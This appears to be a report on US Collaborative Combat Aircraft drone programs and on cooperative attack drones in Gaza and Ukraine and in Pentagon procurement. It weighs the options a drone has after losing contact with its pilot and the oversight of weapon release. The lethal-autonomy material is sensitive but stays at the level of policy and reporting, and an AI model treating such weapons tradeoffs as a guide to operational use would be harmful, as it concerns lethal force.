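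A dogfight suits a trained policy because success is easy to score. The software has to hit one visible opponent without being hit. A pilot's order to a drone may be vaguer, such as to protect a tanker without straying too far from it, and most enemies will be too distant to see. The Air Force therefore learned more about engineering than tactics from the X-62. Its engineers could revise trained software between flights and still fly it safely, but they had a person in the cockpit who could stop it, and the new drones fly with no one aboard.

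In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told planners to assume a fleet of about 1,000 drones, or two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes in April 2024. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in late October, after a delay of several months. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* attributes the delay to Anduril's push for semi-autonomous software. Anduril wanted the aircraft to fly semi-autonomously from the start, and Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, reported that the company emphasised this when discussing the first flight.

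### Separate software for flying and fighting

Flight software handles take-off, landing and staying on a planned path. Mission autonomy lets the drone carry out complex actions after basic directions from a pilot (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, 2026). If a pilot orders a drone to patrol 50 kilometres ahead, the mission autonomy might choose an oval track, decide when to turn, and point the radar towards the most likely threat. The flight software would move the control surfaces and throttle to follow that track, and keep the jet from stalling if the mission autonomy commanded too tight a turn.

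The two programs must be able to exchange information, so the Air Force owns a common standard for the connection, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which every supplier must follow. With a shared standard, six software companies and two aircraft need eight connections, one each, instead of the 12 needed to adapt every company's product to every aircraft. A third aircraft would add one connection instead of six. The standard also makes the Air Force less dependent on any one supplier, since the service can change the software without buying a new jet. CODE's designers had a similar aim when they gave the government ownership of their software.

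The Air Force first flew competing mission autonomy software on the prototypes in February 2026. According to FlightGlobal, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew on the YFQ-42A on 12 February, and Shield AI's Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February. Sidekick controlled its aircraft for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Shield AI said Hivemind handled changes to the mission during the flight. Both companies told FlightGlobal that their software could run on either aircraft, but each program flew on only one in these tests.

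The jets differ physically even under a common standard. The YFQ-42A can carry a missile in an internal bay, while Anduril designed the YFQ-44A to carry weapons externally. External missiles add drag and make an aircraft easier to detect on radar, so the YFQ-44A could use more fuel on the same patrol and be detected sooner. Software used on both jets needs accurate figures for each, and pilots may have to learn that the same order produces different results.

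Frequent updates could also complicate testing. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the approach would let the Air Force deploy the best algorithms rapidly, whoever wrote them. But an update that improves how a drone intercepts an enemy might also change what the drone does after losing contact with its pilot. Engineers would have to repeat the lost-link tests after each update or show that the update could not affect that behaviour.

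On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months ahead of schedule. It ordered three batches of each design but did not disclose their size or price. Trevithick (2026) argues in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* that buying both will help reduce the risk of a program that is still high-risk. Buying both also gives the Air Force a wider choice of uses from the start, because the designs are very different.

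The Air Force bought the mission autonomy separately. It gave six-year contracts to Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. It also funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to compete in two six-month rounds, and plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It can buy licences from any of the six companies, but will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

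The companies are therefore building the aircraft before the Air Force has chosen the software that will control most of what the aircraft do. This is a reasonable way to buy software that improves every few months, but it leaves open how the fielded drones will behave, including when they have no communications link.

### What the pilot tells the drone

For most of their first year, operators on the ground controlled the prototypes. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that both types flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026 but were not controlled from them. Early that October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A.

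The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026). The F-22 and the YFQ-44A drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air. The F-22 pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan over a data link, then directed it through tactical manoeuvres from the cockpit. The drone's software interpreted and carried out the instructions, along with simulated combat tasks. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives".

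A mission plan stays on board and may cover the next hour, so a drone could keep using it after jamming cuts off contact with the pilot. A directive, such as an order to turn towards an approaching aircraft, is out of date within a minute or two. The Air Force has not described the plan it sent in October, but one for protecting a tanker might give the drone a patrol area, the types of aircraft to watch for, a minimum fuel level and a time to leave. Such a plan would combine operating limits with a play.

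The October flight followed rehearsals with General Atomics' Avenger. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported that an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command an Avenger over Nevada on 21 October 2025. General Atomics described a later test in which the drone followed the pilot's commands but also used its own sensors to make independent decisions, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The Avenger tests showed that the cockpit equipment worked, so the engineers did not have to try it for the first time with a new drone.

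The choice of data link will affect how often contact fails. According to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First Fighters To Control Fighter Drone*, the most likely choice was the link F-22s use among themselves, which is hard to intercept or jam. The link between fighter and drone will also be much shorter than one to a distant ground station. Pilots will probably lose contact less often than a Predator crew would under the same jamming, but the drones will spend more time close to the jammers.

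In December 2025, the Navy flew two BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as targets, with Hivemind aboard over a test range off California. A virtual F/A-18 acting as leader ordered them to defend set patrol positions. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*.

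A patrol position suits a drone that may lose contact because it ties the task to a place, so the drone can work out whether an approaching aircraft matters without asking anyone. In the valley search, "keep aircraft away from this ridge" would work better under jamming than "follow me". The order can still go out of date. If the tanker behind the patrol position moves 100 kilometres south, the drones will stay at the old position, where they no longer protect it.

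The Navy did not report cutting the link to test how the BQM-177As would behave. An official said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote-control operator's sight, but the operator may have been in radio contact throughout. The intruders were simulated, so the drones' sensors did not have to find or identify them.

### A crash and two missile launches

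In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed at a General Atomics airport in California. According to Defense One, an error in the autopilot program caused the crash, and the company stopped test flights for a little more than a month. The autopilot is part of the flight software, which is supposed to be the more predictable of the two layers. Any lost-link routine relies on the autopilot, because a drone that correctly chooses to fly home still needs it to get there.

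That same month, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew the other prototype, the YFQ-44A, from Edwards. The unit develops tactics for the drones and began as a small detachment in 2023. Its airmen flew the aircraft themselves instead of leaving the work to engineers or test pilots, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reported. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes sorties that refined procedures for deploying and supporting the aircraft in a contested environment. "Contested" often implies jamming, but the published description is about logistics, and the base reported no trial of lost communications.

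The unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July to practise operating from scattered airfields. In August, five companies brought portable control stations to Ohio for trials, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Ground crews will therefore still help operate the drones, even if fighter pilots give most of the orders in combat. When a pilot cannot reach a drone, it is useful to have a second person who can, as long as the two do not give it conflicting orders.

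In July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target, which exists only in software. On 1 December, Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported a similar shot over the Mojave Desert from the YFQ-42A's internal bay. These tests can show that the missile separates safely, that its motor fires and that the drone passes it the right data, but not whether the drone's sensors would have found a real aircraft or the missile's own radar would have locked on to one.

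The Air Force emphasised that it kept human oversight of weapon release in the July test. That describes the procedure with a working link and does not show whether the aircraft could fire without one.

In November, several of the drones flew together for the first time. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind controlled them in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. When two drones face two intruders, each needs a different target, or both may fire at the leader and let the other intruder through. The drones could follow a prepared play, let the pilot choose, or bid for targets as aircraft do in CBBA. Switching off one drone while the pilot's link is cut, as in the test suggested for Perdix, would help show which method they use.

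A larger trial, Emerald Flag, was due in December 2026. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. An exercise with many aircraft competing for radio channels should give a better idea of how often contact fails than a flight with one fighter and one drone.

### When the pilot is out of reach

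The Air Force does not appear to have published what a Collaborative Combat Aircraft does by default after it loses its link, how long it continues its task, or whether it may fire. It has some reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew that the drones flew home after two minutes without contact would only need to jam them for two minutes. The Air Force also withheld the names of the software companies on security grounds until February 2026.

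The choice is harder than it was for the Predator because air combat moves so fast. Suppose a drone detects an enemy fighter 100 kilometres away, and each aircraft flies towards the other at 900 kilometres per hour. The distance between them shrinks by 30 kilometres every minute. If the drone needs to fire at 60 kilometres, the pilot has 80 seconds to look at the contact and approve the shot. If the link fails for two minutes after the detection, the aircraft will be 40 kilometres apart when it returns, and the enemy may have fired already.

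The table sets out five defaults that designers could choose.

| After losing the pilot, the drone... | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| flies home | friendly forces know where to expect it | a jammer removes its missiles from the fight |
| flies to an agreed meeting point | it may regain a short-range link | an enemy could follow it to the pilot |
| stays on patrol but holds fire | its sensors remain in place | it cannot defend itself or anyone else |
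| attacks only a target the pilot has approved | it completes a decision that a person made | the target may have turned back |
| attacks any aircraft that meets its rules | it keeps defending through the jamming | nobody checks what it is shooting at |

Current Pentagon policy mostly concerns the last two options in the table. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that finishes an approved attack can still count as semi-autonomous, but one that picks new targets cannot. Air Force officials regularly call the drones "semi-autonomous", which suggests they do not intend to use the final option. But they apply the word to the whole aircraft, often to describe how it flies, so it does not reliably indicate what the weapons may do.

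Shield AI has said that its software lets aircraft reroute around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish missions without human intervention. Such software could presumably keep a patrol going during jamming. Whether the Air Force would allow this with live missiles depends on the mission file and the rules of engagement, and officials can change both without changing the aircraft.

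How long a drone should carry on after losing contact depends on its task. It might reasonably guard a tanker for 30 minutes, because tankers often fly a fixed track. In a fast-moving air battle, friendly fighters may have entered its patrol area by then, some perhaps with damaged transponders that no longer identify them. Planners could let the drone keep its sensors on for the full 30 minutes but withdraw its permission to fire after five. A single time limit for everything would either end useful patrols too early or leave permission to attack in force for too long.

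Returning home also carries more risk than it did for a Predator. A fast jet coming from the direction of the enemy, with no pilot to answer the radio, looks much like an attack. Friendly air-defence crews would need to know its route in advance and trust that the jet was following it. If planners change the route for each mission so that the enemy cannot learn it, they have to tell the crews the new route each time.

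### Ghost Bat, Kızılelma and China's drones

Australia started earlier than the United States. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat there and first flew it in February 2021. Tran reports in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* that the US Air Force's experimental unit worked with one on Rota, an island near Guam, from 21 June to 1 July 2026. Boeing said the MQ-28 flew alongside eight kinds of crewed aircraft, including F-35s, F-15EXs and radar planes, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026).

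A Ghost Bat had also fired an AIM-120 in December 2025, but at a real target. The missile destroyed a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. According to Boeing, an F/A-18F shared sensor data with the Ghost Bat, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft oversaw the engagement. Unlike an F-22 pilot, that operator's whole job is to watch the battle. But this arrangement requires large radar aircraft to stay within communication range, and an enemy would try hard to shoot them down or drive them away.

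Turkey reached the same point a few days earlier, in late November 2025, when Baykar's Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea. The Kızılelma, which first flew in December 2022, used its own radar and a Turkish missile, the Gökdoğan. Hitting a real aircraft is stronger evidence of a working weapon than firing at a simulated one. The test did not show how the Kızılelma would choose among several aircraft, or what it would do if it lost contact with its operators during an engagement.

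China has shown more designs and released less information. It displayed several uncrewed jets that look like wingmen for fighters at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Its air force released a film that November of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D, an aircraft built for jamming. Analysts suspect that the second seat in a newer version of the J-20 is for a crew member who directs drones. Film of aircraft flying together does not show how much the drones decide for themselves, and the same was true of film of CETC's swarms.

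None of these countries has publicly described how its drone would pursue a goal after losing contact. The published tests involve flying near crewed aircraft and hitting targets. A demonstration under jamming would be less impressive to watch and would reveal more to an adversary.

### Planned numbers and doubts

The Air Force wants more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade. It then wants at least 500 from the first generation by 2032 and about 1,000 over several generations, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). For now it has prototypes. Company photographs from the first half of 2026 show three of each design, and General Atomics lost one of its aircraft in April. No combat squadron flies the drones yet, and the service expects the first production aircraft to enter operational service towards the end of the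 decade.

The later targets require much faster production. If the Air Force had 150 drones at the end of 2029, it would need almost 120 more each year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. It has asked Congress for nearly $1 billion in the 2027 budget to begin buying them. Helfrich said in March that the price was below the goal of about one-third the price of an F-35. At $30 million each, $1 billion would buy 33 drones, and fewer if some of it went to spare parts or control stations.

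The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would cut nearly $137 million from research and development for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. The research budget pays for work such as testing how the software behaves when something goes wrong, which is easy to postpone because it does not produce more aircraft.

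Many observers worry about the pilot's workload, since an F-22 has only one seat. The OFFSET commanders became exhausted when their software or network failed, and a fighter pilot would have the same problem while dodging missiles. The Air Force's interim solution is a tablet connected to the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin is developing permanent controls for the F-22 and F-35. il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22* (2026) suggests that the workload problem may favour two-seat fighters. The Air Force is considering the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX as later partners for the drones.

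More capable software would reduce the pilot's workload but also give the pilot less say in each decision. A pilot who has to approve every turn for four drones will fall behind. A pilot who assigns each drone a patrol area can concentrate on flying, but has to trust the software with the details. The October flight involved only one drone, so it could not show how to balance workload against control for a team. It also did not test how quickly a pilot could work out, once the links came back, what each of four drones had been doing.

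Another weakness is that both American designs take off from runways, which an enemy can bomb. To address this, small crews practised away from the main bases during the exercises at Creech and Rota. The Marine Corps plans to field its own drone, the MQ-58 Valkyrie, from 2029, and wants to be able to launch it with rockets as well as from a runway. Scattering aircraft makes them harder to destroy on the ground, but small crews at remote airfields depend for their orders on long-distance communications, which an enemy can jam.

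Helfrich has defended the program's speed by arguing that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" beats a perfect one that never arrives. That argument is persuasive for range or weapons, because a drone that carries two missiles is useful even if a later version carries four. It is less clear that lost-link behaviour can be left for later, because a pilot who doesn't know what a drone will do without contact has to keep it close and loses much of the benefit of sending it ahead.

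## Collaborative drones in combat, 2021 to 2026

No Collaborative Combat Aircraft has yet been used in war. The drones that have been used are mostly much smaller and cheaper, and armies were using them in large numbers while the US Air Force was still flying prototypes. Few of these smaller drones cooperated with one another, and those that did worked in small groups.

### Gaza, May 2021

Most accounts date the first combat use of a drone swarm to Israel's 11-day campaign in Gaza in May 2021. Israel Ayer y Hoy (2021), a blog that reproduced a Times of Israel report, describes small groups of quadcopters over the southern Gaza Strip, each drone monitoring its own patch of land. When one detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. A then-secret company of the Paratroopers Brigade reportedly used the swarms dozens of times.

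The defence website Defense Update, in an account carried by the news digest Daily Alert, described a larger role for the drones. It credited the unit with finding and destroying dozens of hidden targets in more than 30 missions, and said the drones then checked the damage. The two accounts are consistent if "destroying" includes finding a target for someone else to hit. Defense Update also dated the unit's first combat use to 6 May, four days before the campaign began, so its details should be treated with some caution.

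If the first version is right, officers set the goal by assigning each drone an area to watch, and the drone only had to detect a launch. The Israeli army has not described other drones taking over a missing drone's area, which would have been a collective decision. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, nevertheless called this a true swarm whose drones made decisions together, though it conceded that little was known about it. Fox News quoted a definition of swarms as "hundreds of drones", which does not fit small flocks.

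The evidence comes mainly from people with a stake in the unit's success. The unit's commander, whom the press called Mem, described Gaza as a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to UAS Vision. Elbit, which made the drones, worked with the unit to improve them during the fighting. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar doubted that these were the world's first swarm attacks. Hamas had nothing like the jamming equipment of a large army, so the campaign was a poor test of what the drones would do when cut off from their operators.

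### Holding a target after the link fails

Both armies in Ukraine jam drones along most of the front. The typical attack drone is a small "first-person view" (FPV) quadcopter, whose pilot watches video from its nose camera and flies it into the target. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres. As the drone descends, trees and buildings block the line of sight to the pilot, and jammers tend to be near the vehicles they protect. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour that loses its link 500 metres from a vehicle still needs 18 seconds to reach it.

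Engineers on both sides responded with software that keeps the drone on target for this last stretch. The pilot selects a vehicle in the video while the link still works, and the software then tracks that part of the image and steers towards it. The drone decides only how to steer, and no other aircraft takes part. The Switchblade 600 could already do something similar.

This much autonomy raises fewer problems than a loitering weapon's search, because the situation has only seconds to change. But the software tracks a pattern in an image and may not identify it as a truck. If the truck drives behind a barn, the software can lose it or lock onto something else. The pilot can no longer call off the attack if the truck turns and shows a red cross on its side.

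Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit would need five to ten drones for each hit without the software and one or two with it. Neither army has published controlled trials that would confirm the estimate. Videos from the front can't confirm it either, because units and manufacturers choose which ones to release.

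### Replacing the radio with a cable

Russian forces began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024 as another way to counter jamming, and Ukrainian forces followed. The drone unwinds a spool of optical fibre as thin as fishing line behind it. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator, so jamming does not affect the drone's control. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) includes a photograph of Ukraine's foreign minister handing fibre-optic drones to a mechanised brigade in September 2025.

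A pilot connected to a drone by fibre-optic cable sees the target until impact and can change their mind at any point, so the drone needs no autonomy. The spool adds weight and reduces range, taking up capacity that could carry a larger warhead or battery. The fibre also restricts the drone's movement and can snag or break. The cable addresses the problem of lost links for individual drones, but each drone still needs its own pilot, so it does not help one person direct several.

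### Swarmer's teams of three

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software meant to let drones coordinate attacks. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were using it in combat. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, a reconnaissance drone in a typical mission maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones decide among themselves which will strike and when.

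According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a Ukrainian officer said that one unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year, mostly with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Tests had used up to 25. Swarmer also said that the drones adapt when a battery runs low, according to Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. Nobody publicly demonstrated that kind of adjustment with Perdix, though the evidence here is again the developer's description.

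With two armed drones, there are only two choices for which goes first, but attacking one at a time can save a drone. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of destroying the target. If both dive together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, and the unit always loses two drones. If the second dives only after the first fails, the chance is still 64 percent, but the unit uses 1.6 drones on average. That saving is modest for cheap drones. The larger gain is that the unit needs fewer pilots, since without the software each of the three drones would need its own.

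How much the drones decide depends on what the operator marks. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that "you set the target and the drones do the rest". If the operator picks a particular dugout, the drones decide only how to attack it, but if the operator marks an area, as The Decoder describes, they may also decide what to hit within it. American policy would treat the second arrangement as a different class of weapon. It is unclear from public accounts which arrangement is usual.

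The officer and the company also did not report how many of the hundred or so missions succeeded, or in how many the drones had lost contact with their operator. Ukraine's Arms Monitor noted that some specialist outlets described the technology as still in testing or cited isolated uses, while others described it as more established. A hundred missions a year is about two a week, which would be routine for one unit but very few for an army on a front of more than 1,000 kilometres.

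Swarmer's software has quickly taken on harder tasks. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, about a year before the report, and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Laying mines at known points is simpler because the points do not move and the drones do not have to judge whether an attack has worked. According to Defense One, the company next plans to combine attack drones with wheeled robots that fire grenades.

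### The airfield strikes of June 2025

In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers and other aircraft deep inside Russia with FPV drones. NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, put the number of drones at 117. Truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the drones in containers to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the airfields. The container roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out.

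Accounts differ on whether people flew the drones. The Security Service of Ukraine said its best drone operators gathered at a control point and carried out the plan. A source in the service told Kyiv Post that operators had flown the drones remotely in real time from thousands of kilometres away. However, Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* concluded that preset routes or onboard guidance were highly likely, because there were probably no operators nearby and the drones moved in ways typical of a machine.

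Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) offers a way to reconcile them. The drones used the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, which could keep them on their paths when the pilots temporarily lost the signal. Steering through an autopilot would also produce the smooth, machine-like flight that Grey Dynamics noticed, and a pilot whose connection has a delay of about a second has good reason to let the autopilot do most of the steering. Most likely, then, pilots controlled the drones and the autopilot followed a stored path when the signal dropped, although the SBU has not published flight records that would prove it.

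A stored path worked better here than it would have in the valley search, because the bombers were parked in known places and the flight took only minutes, so the plan had little time to go out of date. Chatham House also cites reports that the Ukrainians had trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that drones would hit the weak spots. If so, the Ukrainians had also largely chosen the aiming points before take-off.

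The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, a third of Russia's strategic aviation fleet. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed around ten. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found that the strikes had damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of the five bases. The attack on the fifth, Ukrainka, failed when munitions exploded on the way there. Because of satellite pictures, the damage is much better documented than Swarmer's missions, but the pictures cannot show how much of the flying people did.

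The SBU coordinated the drones by choosing the bases, trucks and launch times. It described skilled operators and long preparation, and did not mention drones dividing the bombers among themselves.

### Replicator and its software

The war in Ukraine made speed and numbers a priority for the Pentagon. Its Replicator initiative for cheap autonomous systems did not require them to collaborate, and a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that they might operate as swarms or individually. One of Replicator's first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a single weapon with narrow autonomy.

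In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial companies, announced contracts for two software projects. ORIENT was meant to make the network more resilient, so that commands could still reach uncrewed systems when some links failed. Under the other, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were to write software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles of different kinds. Both are needed under jamming, because one person cannot direct that many vehicles even over a better network, and teaming software has to estimate what the other vehicles are doing when they cannot communicate.

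The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have published how either project performed with its links cut or what kind of goal a commander would give an ACT team, so the contracts are evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted.

Replicator missed its target of fielding thousands of systems by August 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that current and former officials put deliveries by the deadline in the hundreds. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. According to The Washington Times (2025), the exact number is classified, and Replicator's supporters say its more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. That may be true, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a count of drones.

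In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that all of Replicator had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. A memorandum of 29 June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), put that group under a single manager for uncrewed systems, whose responsibilities include "Swarming Software". On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

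A single manager could at least require common standards, and the memorandum grants that power. But every reorganisation also puts new people in charge of deciding what collaborative software is for, and by mid-2026 the software contracts of 2024 had passed through three sets of managers.

### Orders and deliveries

The Pentagon is making its largest purchase of small attack drones through a separate program called Drone Dominance, which holds competitions called Gauntlets and orders from the best performers. The U.S. Department of War initially spoke of about 300,000 drones by 2027. West (2026) told the Senate the goal was more than 200,000 by January 2028. The budget is about $1.1 billion, or roughly $5,500 a drone for 200,000 drones.

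Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones after the first competition, fewer than the 30,000 it had predicted. Deliveries then fell behind. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blamed a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which rules out the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on.

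| Effort | Goal | Publicly known deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | thousands by August 2025 | hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, first competition | 22,320 ordered, all due within 4.5 months | 13,440 by 25 August 2026, after more than five months |
| Drone Dominance, whole program | over 200,000 by January 2028 | the deliveries above, with about 60,000 more drones planned in September 2026 |

The 13,440 drones are 60 percent of the first order and less than 7 percent of the whole goal. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything, and some of those drones were still awaiting inspection. The drones improved quickly. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24 percent reached 10 kilometres in the first competition, while all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15. The second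 competition's two categories, deep strike and close-quarters battle, did not test how drones work together.

Larger one-way attack drones reached combat sooner. The LUCAS, modelled on Iran's Shahed, costs around $35,000, according to Defense News (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of them in December 2025. The squadron used them against Iran on 28 February 2026 (The War Zone, *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, 2026), the first time American forces had used this class of drone in combat.

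Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family as simple aircraft that fly a preset path and rely on numbers and low cost to be effective. Planners therefore set the whole goal before launch, so losing contact changes little. Central Command did not mention cooperation between the drones when it announced the attack.

In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous" and counter-drone systems to the region during 2026. According to the breakdown reproduced in Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), over 24,000 were counter-drone systems and just over 1,300, about one in twenty, were one-way attack drones.

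### Large swarms or single drones

So far, single drones with little or no autonomy have greatly outnumbered collaborative ones. Roblin estimates that Ukraine and Russia build many millions of FPV drones a year, nearly all of which have one pilot and one target. The officer's hundred Swarmer missions used between 300 and 800 drones. If 20 other units had each flown as many, the total would still be under 17,000, which is less than 2 percent of one million.

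There are good reasons for that. A drone can hold a target without contact with anyone, whereas a team whose members lose contact with each other may send two drones to the same place. A unit can also test target-holding software on one drone in an afternoon and change it the following week. Teaming software has to work with every member of the team, and soldiers have to trust it with several warheads at once. When a drone costs a few hundred dollars, sending a second one is often cheaper than coordinating the first two.

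The same record also fits a more hopeful view of cooperation. In 2022 nobody could buy teaming software that worked on cheap quadcopters, so its absence from the early fighting is weak evidence against it. Swarmer went from laying mines to attacking troops in about a year, and its tests with 25 drones suggest that the limit of eight in combat reflects caution as much as technology. Cooperation should also become more valuable if trained pilots are scarcer than drones. A pilot who flies one drone at a time needs six flights to make six attacks, while a pilot who directs teams of three needs only two if the software works.

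The case for small teams is plausible, and comparing hits per operator with and without the software would do much to settle it. There is much less evidence for large cooperating swarms. The flocks used in Gaza were small, Swarmer's teams had at most eight drones, and Spiderweb's 117 drones followed a plan that people had coordinated beforehand. The biggest attacks of these wars used many drones that flew separately to preselected targets.
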